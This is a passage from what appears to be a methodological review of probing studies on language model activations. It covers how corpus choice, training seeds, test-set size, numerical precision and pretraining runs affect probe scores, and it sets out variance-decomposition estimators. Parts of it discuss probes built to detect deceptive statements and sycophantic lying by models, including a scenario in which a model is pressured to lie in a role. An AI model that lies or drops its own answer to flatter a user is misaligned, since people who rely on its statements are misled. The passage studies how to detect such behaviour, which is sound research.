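The corpus effect came almost entirely from the instructions rather than the facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than a statement's content. This is plausible, but the design would favour the result anyway, because each fact appears under both instructions and so cannot predict the label. In the setting they adopted for later experiments, they also left out the last five tokens of each response, which often hides whether the statement is true. A change of topic can matter far more in a corpus where the text itself determines the label, such as Poulis and colleagues' city sentences.

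Changing the instruction pair can also affect either the wording, as when "Always tell the truth" becomes "Be honest in your responses", or what the label means, as when a contrast about lying becomes one about concealing sources. The 70.6% includes both effects, and the published shares do not separate them. If the sweep included the control pairs, they would also add to that figure, because a probe that distinguishes jokes from literal answers would not be expected to detect lies.

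The study did not include the seed as a factor, so it can't show how corpus variance compares with seed variance. The seed probably contributed little, since the probe was a penalized logistic regression, but nobody measured this. The layer's share of the variance may not hold for the whole model, because all three layers are at or past the midpoint of Gemma's 42 layers. A complete scan would include early layers, where probes often do much worse, and would very likely give the layer a larger share.

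More generally, each share depends on how widely the researchers varied the other factors. Suppose they had chosen more similar instructions and halved the standard deviation of the instruction effect. Its variance would fall to a quarter, from 70.6 to about 17.7 units. If everything else stayed the same, the total would be about 47 units, and the instruction's share would be 38%. The layer's share would rise from 2.7% to 5.7%, even though the effect of the layers hadn't changed.

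### Corpus size and difficulty

Two corpora can also give different scores because one is larger. Wu and Wei measured the effect of size with 20 base models from five families and between 32 and one million labelled training texts. They express the result as probe error, E = 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. With N for the number of model parameters and D for the number of labels, the error follows

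E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

Here E(N) is the floor, the error that remains when labels are plentiful. With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is at chance. When D equals D₀, the fraction is one half and the error is halfway between chance and the floor. The floor falls as model size increases. For Qwen2.5 models on the task of judging whether a statement is true, each doubling of model size multiplies the floor by 0.86.

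Larger models also need fewer labels. On the same task, D₀ was 8,200 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for the one with 72 billion. If one team had 500 labels and another had 2,000 from the same source, by these fits they would get AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.89 on the largest model, and about 0.52 and 0.56 on the smallest. A reader who knew only the two scores for the largest model might well attribute the gap of 0.09 to the content of the corpora, even though it comes entirely from their size.

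These numbers are for a probe that reads all layers and scores every token. A logistic regression on the last token at one layer, which is closer to what a scan uses, approaches its error floor with fewer labels, but its error falls more gradually. On Qwen2.5-32B, the simpler probe was better below about 9,100 labels, and the larger one was better above that. A label count that is ample for one task may be far too small for another. Wu and Wei also fitted D₀ as B/√N, with N in billions and one constant B per task. In the Qwen2.5 family, B was 111 for detecting harmful requests inside injected documents and 3,427 for judging truth.

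An easy corpus can create the opposite problem by hiding real differences. On half of the 14 public datasets whose words give the label away, the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more with 32 labels. With the most labels available for each dataset, it scored between 0.898 and 1 on all 14. Scores this close to the maximum have little room to vary, so a scan could look very stable across seeds, layers and even corpora only because the tasks are too easy.

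Wu and Wei used three seeds per setting, and each seed also determined which training texts they drew. The differences between seeds therefore include an effect that many other studies would attribute to the corpus.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar datasets

Researchers have tested truth probes across datasets more often than most other probes, and the earlier results disagreed. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on the 2023 model Llama 2 13B, one for each combination of 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers. Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy that training directly on the other datasets gave. That threshold is lenient, because if the best probe on a two-choice dataset reaches 70%, another passes with just over 56%, when guessing would give 50%. The datasets also clustered by source paper, and each paper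 had its own prompt format, so some of the transfer may have come from shared templates.

The results in two other papers were less encouraging. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B generally failed on new tasks. Their labels had a different meaning from those in many of the more optimistic studies, because their probes judged the model's own answers rather than ready-made statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that transfer depended on the training set. Probes trained on definitions of words did better on other data than probes trained on the locations of cities, which they attribute to the wider range of topics in the definitions.

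Ying and colleagues reconcile much of this. They collected statements that are true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a fictional story, or as ethical judgements. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. But all of these probes had an AUROC of only around 0.55 on two other corpora: one in which the model abandons its own earlier answer to agree with the user (sycophantic lying), and the one in which the user expects false statements. Probes trained directly on each of these corpora scored above 0.95.

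They also found a good way to predict when transfer will work. Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between their weight vectors, as Poulis and colleagues did. This measure gives every direction in the activation space equal importance, but in Ying and colleagues' data almost all the variation lies in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The other dimensions barely affect any score, yet they can make two similar probes look unrelated. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

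similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This is the correlation between the scores that probes A and B give to the test texts. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The close fit is not very surprising, because probe B had been trained on the test corpus and classified it almost perfectly, so any probe that agrees with B must do well. The result still means that, without a transfer test, a right angle between two probes is poor evidence that they disagree.

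### Measurement error or different properties?

When scores differ greatly between corpora, the corpora may be imperfect measures of the same property, like two exams in one subject. The differences then come from wording, size and difficulty, and averaging over more corpora should reduce their effect. But the corpora may also represent different properties that share a name, in which case an average would not describe any of them.

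Natarajan and colleagues believe that deception covers several different properties. The single best probe raised the mean AUROC over ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721, while probing for the best form of deception for each dataset raised it to 0.797. They chose these forms after seeing the results, which inflates the 0.797. But the choice was not just luck, because a probe selected on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice.

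Scores below chance are harder to explain as noise, because random error pulls AUROC towards 0.5, not past it. The standard probe scored 0.374, roughly three standard errors below chance, on a dataset of about 200 responses in which models come under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks it about a known software problem. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on statements violating the user's expectations also scored well below chance on ordinary truth, at 0.28.

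Yet a reversed score does not prove that there are two properties. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes also reversed on negated sentences, and few people would say that "Paris is not in Australia" involves another kind of truth. The probes had learned a cue tied to the template. Such an error is systematic within one corpus but may cancel out over many corpora with different templates.

A probe trained on several corpora together can succeed by adding up a separate truth direction for each, so its success doesn't show that the corpora share one. Suppose activations have two entries. The first indicates truth in corpus A and is always zero in corpus B, and the second does the reverse. A probe with weights (1, 1) then classifies both corpora perfectly. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their corpora together, and it worked well on every one of them, including the two on which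 other probes had failed. They infer that the model has a general truth direction that training on a single corpus can miss, but their probe could also have combined separate directions.

Their steering experiments give this suspicion some support. Pushing the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. They also compared the chat models with their base versions, which have not been trained to act as assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. A gap between the corpora caused only by flaws in the texts should not depend this much on how the model was trained.

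The evidence therefore suggests that sycophantic lying and ordinary truth are different properties, and that the disagreement between corpora of affirmative and negated facts is measurement error. Many cases will be less clear, and how researchers classify them affects the corpus variance, which covers only corpora that represent the same property. This variance would be small across Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth and much larger if sycophantic lying were included. Researchers should use the labelling rules to decide which corpora belong together before they see any scores. Otherwise they could make almost any probing map look stable by deciding that a corpus that disagrees measures something else.

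## Variation from test items, numerical precision and the probed model

Two corpora that represent the same property equally well would still usually give different scores, because researchers test each probe on a limited number of examples. Scores can also change with the numerical precision of the model's calculations, the pretraining run that produced the model, and the tokens that the probe reads. Retraining a probe with another seed measures little or none of this variation.

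### How much a finite test set matters

Suppose a probe classifies a share p of all texts of some kind correctly, and a researcher tests it on m independent texts of that kind. Each text scores 1 if the probe is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 1 has probability p and lies 1 − p from the mean, while a score of 0 has probability 1 − p and lies p from the mean. The variance of one score is therefore

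p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging m independent scores divides this variance by m, so the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ_T² = p(1 − p) / m

For a probe with a true accuracy of 85%, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is 5.2 percentage points with 48 test texts and 1.1 points with 1,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many texts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, using the measured accuracy in place of the unknown p. This substitution works badly near 100%. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*, the formula gives an error of zero if a probe gets every test text right. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 92.6% to 100% for 48 correct answers out of 48. AUROC is not an average over single texts, so researchers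 can use the bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw a new test set from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and measure how much the score varies.

### When test examples are not independent

Many probing corpora contain texts built from the same template, or matched pairs such as Wu and Wei's minimal pairs. If a probe gets one text from a template right, it will often get the others right too, so each additional text provides less information. With V texts per template and a correlation of ρ between the results of two texts from the same template, the effective number of test texts is

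m_eff = m / (1 + (V − 1)ρ)

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect for a language model that solved school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.24 points with 100 problems from only 10 templates. The correlation within templates (ρ) was about 0.74, so by the formula the second set was equivalent to about 13 independent problems. These results are for a model's answers rather than for probes, and ρ varies a lot. It was only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository.

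Matched pairs usually also reduce the effective number. If ρ is 0.5, 80 texts in 40 pairs give about the same precision as 53 independent texts. But the correlation can also be negative. A probe that reacts only to the words both texts share will give them the same label and get exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50% on any set of such pairs, with no test-item noise.

In either case, the researcher can calculate a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each pair or template before squaring them:

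SE = (1/m) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Here s_ic is the score of text i in group c, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. On three language model benchmarks, Miller found clustered errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as the simple ones. The method needs a fair number of groups, because in Qiu's tests with only 10 templates, 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time.

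### Seeds usually share a test set and corpora usually don't

Researchers who retrain a probe with five seeds usually test all five probes on the same texts. If those texts happen to be easy, all five scores are too high by about the same amount, and the spread between them doesn't show this error. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that varying the training seed cannot reveal the noise from the choice of benchmark questions. A small part of that noise does remain in the seed spread, because probes trained with different seeds disagree on some texts, and the number of such texts in the test set depends partly on luck.

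A new corpus, by contrast, normally brings its own test set, so the spread over corpora includes all of the test-item noise. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 85% on each of several corpora, and each corpus has 48 independent test texts. The scores would still have a standard deviation of 5.2 points over corpora, while every seed might give the same score within a corpus. The researcher has to subtract the test-item variance from the corpus variance before comparing the spread over corpora with the spread over seeds.

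This asymmetry depends on the design. The spread over corpora also omits most of the noise if the corpora supply only training texts and all probes share one test set, as in Natarajan and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 deception probes. The spread over seeds includes some of the noise if the seed also sets the train/test split, as in a three-seed replication by Reblitz-Richardson.

Zhang and colleagues varied the settings of their probe for uncertain passages, and also retrained it with five seeds per language model and scored all five probes on the same passages. The standard deviation of AUROC was between 0.005 and 0.017. As they note, this reflects training randomness and not differences in the evaluation set. It therefore doesn't show how much AUROC would vary on new passages.

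### Three seeds on 48 sentences

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied whether language models represent who is meant to act in a sentence. For example, Mary is meant to leave in "John told Mary to leave", but John is in "John promised Mary to leave". Their benchmark has 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. They tested each sentence with a probe trained on the other 47, and repeated everything with three seeds.

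Every reported accuracy for these seeds is a multiple of 1/48, so it can be converted into a number of sentences. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these counts, using the formula for σ_T and the average accuracy over the three seeds.

| Model | Correct out of 48, by seed | Standard deviation over seeds (points) | Test-item noise σ_T (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45, 45, 43 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
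| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 40, 39, 43 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48, 47, 47 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 39, 40, 40 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30, 30, 30 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29, 23, 30 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31, 29, 35 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

For the first model, the 4-point difference between seeds amounts to two sentences. Llama-3.2-1B Instruct shows no variation between seeds, but a different set of 48 sentences could easily have moved its score by 7 points. Gemma-4 E4B Base is the only model whose spread over seeds is larger than the test-item noise, and even that spread is about what one would expect if each seed independently had a 57% chance of getting each sentence right. The probes have no weight penalty, so starting weights can matter, but 48 sentences are too few to measure how much.

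Test-item noise is probably larger than in the table, because the 48 sentences are 16 groups of translations. When Lu and colleagues resampled whole groups, the 95% intervals for their individual results were 23 to 42 points wide, or standard errors of roughly 6 to 11 points.

They use the three seeds to rule out probe training as an explanation for their main finding, that probes recover more than the models express in their answers. That is reasonable for the largest gap, 65 points, but smaller differences are less certain. With the first seed, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B gets 45 sentences right in the base version and 40 in the instruction-tuned version, a drop of 10.4 points. Both versions are tested on the same sentences, so the uncertainty depends on how often the two probes disagree. If the second probe misses five sentences that the first got right and gains none, the standard error of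 the drop is 4.4 points. If it misses eight and gains three, the standard error is 6.7 points, and the drop could well be chance. The published accuracies would be the same in both cases, so it helps if researchers also release the result for each test item.

### Batch size and numerical precision

Computers store activations with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once. Two teams using the same model and texts may therefore get slightly different activations.

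Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether this matters for probes. The study covers three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and three number formats, float32 and the less precise float16 and bfloat16. Khatri trained 768 linear and nonlinear probes to detect spam or the sentiment of film reviews. He trained each probe on activations produced with one configuration, then tested it on activations from the same texts produced with the others.

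For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points in 1,392 comparisons, and in 74% of them it did not change at all. Among individual verdicts, 0.076% changed. In the larger test set, which had 1,066 texts, 0.47 points is a net difference of five texts. Test-item noise for a test set of that size is about 1.1 points at 85% accuracy.

Probes that read generated text were less stable. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then differs. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the token at position 20 in a quarter of the texts. Across all the configurations, 12.9% of verdicts at that position changed where the generated text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it had not. The changes in verdicts largely cancelled out, so accuracy changed by at most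 2.35 points. They therefore matter little for a scan, but more for a monitor that has to decide about each conversation. Researchers can avoid most of this variation by saving the generated text once and using it for every probe.

Khatri trained each probe with a single seed, so the study cannot show whether numerical noise is larger than seed variance. It also covers only two fairly easy tasks.

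Some precision problems are errors rather than noise. Khatri had to exclude Gemma-3-4B in float16 because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold. The probe's own arithmetic can also fail. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a probe that averaged activations over tokens scored near chance because it ran in bfloat16. Its class scores were in the thousands, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 8 to 16 apart, so the format could not resolve the difference of about 1 that decided the prediction. Running the probe in float32 fixed the problem, which more seeds would not have done.

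### Retraining the language model

Language models are also trained with random seeds, which set their starting weights and the order of their training data. Retraining the probe with more seeds can't tell us whether another pretraining run would have given the same probing map. This matters for claims about an architecture or a training method, but not for claims about one released model, such as how well a monitor works on Llama 3.1 8B.

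In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide ten pretraining runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, and found largely consistent results across runs. However, two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and unusually low benchmark accuracy. A researcher who had only one of these outliers could have retrained the probe many times without noticing that the model was unusual. The study's probes combine all layers with learned weights, so the results don't show whether a layer-by-layer scan would peak at the same layer in each run.

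In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models, the largest with 124 million parameters, up to 50 times with different seeds. They then compared the models' attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step, layer by layer. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average similarity between runs fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was considerably more stable, which is encouraging because most scans probe the residual stream. But Bali and colleagues measured its overall similarity, and a probe may depend on a few directions that have little effect on that measure.

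Larger models are not necessarily more stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the training data stayed the same. This result is only a reason for caution, because it concerns benchmark accuracy rather than probe accuracy. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model several times, so those who scan a single run should limit their conclusions to that model.

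### Token position and pooling

Probing results can change with the researcher's choice of which token to read or how to combine several tokens into one vector, although this is not random variation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares three options for detecting environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics. Max pooling, which takes the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens, worked best for social and governance topics.

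Sometimes the choice hardly matters, for a reason that is easy to derive. Take two texts of L tokens that differ only in the last one. In models that read from left to right, earlier activations cannot depend on later tokens, so the two texts have the same activations everywhere except at the end. The difference between their averages is then

(1/L) Σ_t (h_t⁺ − h_t⁻) = (h_L⁺ − h_L⁻) / L

which is the last-token difference divided by the length. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirms this on real activations. Pooling changed some of the numbers in that study but none of its conclusions.

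Training a probe on one choice of tokens and testing it on another is riskier. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token lost accuracy when they were applied to every token and the highest score was used. The study had no direction fitted to all tokens for comparison, so this result shows only that a last-token direction transfers poorly to other tokens.

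Researchers should choose the token position and pooling rule before seeing any test scores, and use the same rule for every seed and corpus. If they pick the best of three rules for each corpus, some of the apparent difference between corpora will come from the rules. Trying three rules at each of 32 layers also produces 96 scores, and the highest will tend to be too high by luck. Picking the best layer by its score causes the same problem.

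## Separating seed variance from corpus variance

Even when the layer, token position and pooling rule are fixed in advance, probe scores still vary with the seed and the corpus. To measure how much each contributes, a researcher has to train probes with several seeds on each of several corpora and then divide the variance of the scores between the two sources.

### The law of total variance

The division relies on a general result from probability theory, the law of total variance. Applied to probes, it states that the variance of accuracy equals the variance between the average accuracies of different corpora plus the average variance within a corpus. Let A be the accuracy of one trained probe, C its corpus and S its seed. Then

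Var(A) = Var_C(E_S[A | C]) + E_C[Var_S(A | C)]

Here E_S[A | C] is the accuracy on corpus C averaged over all possible seeds. Its variance over corpora is the corpus variance, σ_C². The second term is the seed variance, σ_S², which is the variance over seeds on each corpus, averaged over corpora.

A score's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its corpus mean plus the corpus mean's deviation from the overall mean. The first deviation averages to zero within every corpus, so it is uncorrelated with the second. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add, which is why the law of total variance has no third term for covariance.

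Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, used the law of total variance to divide the variance of a neural network's predictions into parts due to the choice of training set and the randomness of training. Neal trained 100 networks of each size, using ten seeds on each of ten training sets. Neal also derived both parts mathematically for linear regression. The starting weights contribute no variance when there are at least as many independent training examples as weights. With fewer examples, they contribute an amount that depends on how much of the test input lies outside the directions that the training examples span. The same mechanism lets probes trained without a weight penalty give different predictions on unfamiliar texts when their seeds differ.

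### A model for one layer

For a single layer, the law leads to a simple model:

accuracy = overall mean + corpus effect + seed effect within the corpus

A_cs = μ + C_c + S_s(c)

The corpus effect C_c is the same for every probe trained on corpus c, while the seed effect S_s(c) is drawn anew for each training run. Both have mean zero, with variances σ_C² and σ_S² respectively.

In the model, the corpora are a random sample from all corpora that could represent the property. In practice, researchers use existing corpora or write a few new ones, so σ_C² applies to corpora similar to those in the study and may be too small for others.

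The usual calculations also assume that the variance over seeds is the same on every corpus, which can be badly wrong. Cho and colleagues, for example, found standard deviations over seeds from below 0.01 to about 0.20 AUROC. If a study covered one setting at each extreme, the average variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.14, which describes neither setting. The law of total variance still holds, but researchers should report the spread over seeds for each corpus as well as the average.

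### Nested and crossed designs

In a crossed design, every seed is used with every corpus. In a nested design, each corpus has its own set of seeds. Many probing studies look crossed because researchers reuse the same few seed numbers for every corpus. Cho and colleagues, for instance, used 42, 123 and 456.

A seed such as 42 only sets the starting point of a random number generator. It produces one batch order on a corpus of 1,000 texts and an unrelated order on a corpus of 600. A seed that happens to give a helpful order on the first corpus is no more likely than any other seed to give one on the second, so researchers should normally treat seeds as nested within corpora.

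There are exceptions. If all activation vectors have the same length, seed 42 can give a probe the same starting weights on every corpus, and poor starting weights might hurt an unconverged probe on all of them. A clearer exception is a study that trains one probe per seed and tests each probe on several corpora. Each seed then identifies the same trained probe on every corpus, so the design is crossed.

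Some designs cannot separate seed variance from corpus variance. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which probes image-generating models, repeats each main condition three times. Each repetition changes the training subset as well as the starting weights, batch order and dropout, while the test set stays fixed. On one image dataset, the median standard deviation over repetitions was 0.75 accuracy points. The repetitions show that the main patterns don't depend on one training subset or one fitted probe, but the standard deviation combines seed and corpus effects, a limitation noted in the paper. Separating them requires at least two corpora, with at least two seeds on at least one of them. The formulas below use the same number of seeds on each corpus.

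### The estimators

With n_C corpora and n_S seeds on each, the researcher calculates two quantities, which statisticians call mean squares:

MS_within = Σ_c Σ_s (A_cs − Ā_c)² / (n_C(n_S − 1))

MS_between = n_S Σ_c (Ā_c − Ā)² / (n_C − 1)

Ā_c is the mean accuracy on corpus c, and Ā is the mean of all scores. MS_within is the variance over seeds within each corpus, averaged across corpora, so it estimates σ_S² directly. MS_between is n_S times the variance of the corpus means.

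The corpus means differ partly because the corpora differ and partly because each mean comes from only a few seeds. Averaging over n_S seeds leaves a seed variance of σ_S²/n_S in each mean, so the means have a variance of σ_C² + σ_S²/n_S. Multiplied by n_S, this becomes n_Sσ_C² + σ_S², which is the value MS_between has on average. Subtracting MS_within removes the seed part, and dividing by n_S leaves the corpus variance:

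σ̂_S² = MS_within

σ̂_C² = (MS_between − MS_within) / n_S

### Three corpora with three seeds each

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A researcher trains probes at one layer on three corpora, with three seeds per corpus.

| Corpus | Accuracies | Mean | Squared distances from the corpus mean, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.80, 0.82, 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.0002 |
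| C | 0.86, 0.85, 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.0002 |

The last column adds up to 0.0006. Each corpus has three scores and so contributes two degrees of freedom, which makes six in all:

MS_within = 0.0006 / 6 = 0.0001

The overall mean is 0.86, and the corpus means lie 0.05 above it, 0.05 below it and exactly on it:

MS_between = 3 × (0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0) / 2 = 0.0075

The two variances follow from these:

σ̂_S² = 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.010

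σ̂_C² = (0.0075 − 0.0001) / 3 ≈ 0.00247, a standard deviation of 0.050

The corpus share is 0.00247 / (0.00247 + 0.0001), or 96%. This ratio is also called the intraclass correlation, because it equals the correlation between the scores of two probes trained on the same corpus with different seeds.

A crossed analysis of the same scores would be a mistake if the seeds are nested, because the seed numbers are then only labels and reordering the scores within a corpus should not change the result. If the researcher listed the scores for corpus B as 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and those for corpus C as 0.85, 0.86, 0.87, the first seed would appear in a crossed analysis to lower accuracy by exactly 0.01 on every corpus, and the third to raise it by 0.01. In the original order, the same analysis would give effects of about 0.007. The nested analysis gives the same result in any order.

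### When the estimate is negative

Although a variance cannot be negative, the estimate σ̂_C² is negative whenever MS_between is smaller than MS_within, meaning that the corpus means are closer together than expected from seed noise alone. If all three means in the example had been 0.86, the estimate would have been −0.0001/3, or about −0.00003.

A negative estimate of corpus variance usually means the variance is too small for the study to detect. Such estimates are common. If three corpora had no effect on the scores and the scores were normally distributed, a design with three seeds per corpus would give a negative estimate 58% of the time.

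Researchers conventionally set negative variance estimates to zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, does this before calculating any summary figures. It's still useful to publish the original values, because an average of estimates from several studies will be too high if the negative ones have been set to zero.

### Why the raw spreads are misleading

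It is tempting to skip the subtraction and compare the standard deviation over corpora with the standard deviation over seeds. This overstates the corpus effect, because the raw spread over corpora also contains seed noise and, if each corpus has its own test set, test-item noise:

variance of the corpus means ≈ σ_C² + σ_S²/n_S + σ_T²

In the example, seed noise hardly matters, but test-item noise does. If each corpus has 200 independent test texts, the formula for a finite test set gives a σ_T² of about 0.86 × 0.14 / 200, or 0.0006. Subtracting this from 0.00247 leaves 0.00187, so the corpus standard deviation falls from 0.050 to about 0.043. The variance of a single score then divides as follows.

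| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.00187 | 73% |
| Test items | 0.00060 | 23% |
| Seed | 0.00010 | 4% |

The corpora still matter most, but a quarter of the apparent corpus effect came from the limited number of test texts. With only 48 test texts per corpus, σ_T² would be about 0.0025, and roughly the same nine scores would provide no evidence of a corpus effect. If all probes share one test set, the researcher should not subtract σ_T².

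The raw comparison can show a corpus effect where none exists. In another invented example, the true accuracy is 86% on every corpus, the seed standard deviation is 0.020, and each corpus has 200 test texts. A researcher who trains one probe per corpus should expect a standard deviation across corpora of about √(0.0004 + 0.0006), or 0.032. This is 1.6 times the seed standard deviation, so the corpora would appear to matter more than the seeds.

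Shares of variance have the same problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. It reports the variance among the average scores of four autoencoder variants as an uncorrected share of the total variance, and warns that noise alone would also give a share above zero. With three corpora and three seeds, corpora with no effect would get an uncorrected share of about 25%, because the corpus means would still have a third of the seed variance.

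Adding more corpora doesn't remove this error, because each one contributes the same bias to the average. Wang tested the equivalent correction on language model benchmarks, with questions in place of corpora and repeated answers in place of seeds. With five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the between-question variance in the difference between two models had a relative error of 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

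### How certain the mean and the variances are

The overall mean in the example is 0.86, but it comes from only three corpora. Three corpus means leave two degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier of a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the familiar 1.96:

0.86 ± 4.30 × 0.05 / √3 = 0.86 ± 0.12

The mean over all comparable corpora could plausibly lie between 0.74 and 0.98. A researcher who treated the nine scores as independent would report 0.86 ± 0.03, an interval less than a third as wide. That interval is too narrow because three probes on the same corpus share its corpus effect, so they provide little more information about other corpora than one probe does.

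Adding test texts makes such a mistake worse. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated evaluations in which scores depend on the prompt wording and on the language model that acts as judge. As the number of test items grew, the usual 95% intervals, which reflect only that number, contained the true value less often because they narrowed while the errors from the prompt and the judge stayed the same size.

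The corpus standard deviation is very uncertain. If effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the corpus means in the example runs from 0.026 to 0.31. The upper end exceeds 0.25, the largest value possible for accuracies between 0.5 and 1, so three corpora put practically no upper limit on the corpus effect. The seed standard deviation has six degrees of freedom and a much narrower interval, from 0.006 to 0.022. The comparison between the two is still fairly reliable, because the interval for the corpus share runs from 76% to over 99% before subtracting test-item noise. Three corpora can therefore be enough to show that corpora matter more than seeds, but not how much corpora matter.

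### Mixed-effects models

The formulas above apply only when every corpus has the same number of seeds and there are only two sources of variation. Mixed-effects models also work when these conditions don't hold. They combine fixed effects, which are specific values the researcher wants to know, with random effects, which are treated as draws from a larger population and described by their variance. In the one-layer model, the overall mean is a fixed effect, and the corpora and seeds are random effects.

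*Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014) describes a widely used program for fitting them. In its notation, the one-layer model is

accuracy ~ 1 + (1 | corpus)

The first 1 stands for the overall mean, and (1 | corpus) gives each corpus its own random offset. With one row of data per trained probe, the remaining variance is the seed variance. A researcher who has saved the result for every test text can add a random effect for the texts within each corpus, so that the model estimates test-item noise and it doesn't have to be subtracted by hand. Each of these results is either right or wrong, so the model usually needs to be logistic.

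For balanced data, the standard fitting method gives the same variance estimates as calculating them from the mean squares, unless an estimate would be negative. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial with simulated data, Kishore (2026) found that the two methods agreed to three decimal places. Deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no variance estimate by more than 0.001, so a few failed training runs need not invalidate an analysis.

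In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) applied such a model to a published method for training a text summariser. They trained the summariser with every combination of three regularisation strengths, two noise types and five seeds, 30 runs in all. Depending on the quality measure, the seed accounted for 0.2% to 0.7% of the variance in the scores of individual summaries, and the regularisation strength for 8% to 28%. The best run slightly beat the older method, but across all settings the older method was better. These shares depend on the choice of settings, since the regularisation strengths differed by a factor of 100. But five seeds at one setting would have missed almost all of the variation that reversed the comparison.

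### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory comes from educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the examiner and the exam questions as well as on the student. The researcher first decides which conditions to accept as equally good, such as any trained examiner or any exam on the same syllabus. A student's score is one draw from the scores the student could have received under those conditions. Each kind of condition, such as the examiner or the exam, is called a facet. The researcher varies the facets, estimates a variance for each facet and each interaction between them, and can use these estimates to project how reliable a larger study would be.

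For a probe, the seed and the corpus are natural facets. Agreement across one facet provides no information about agreement across the other. Kishore's tutorial illustrates this with simulated language-model ratings of students' writing. When the same model rated the texts repeatedly with the same prompt, agreement between runs was 0.91 to 0.94. But the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that reflects stable differences between the texts, was only 0.74 for a single rating once prompt wording and model choice counted as sources of error. Retraining a probe with new seeds on one corpus is like repeating those runs, and the results can look very reliable because the corpus is held fixed.

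The researcher also has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. Messing treats prompt wordings as random, because the conclusion should hold for untested wordings too, and usually treats judge models as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately. The wordings must all measure the same thing. Similarly, variance across corpora is meaningful only if the corpora all represent the same property.

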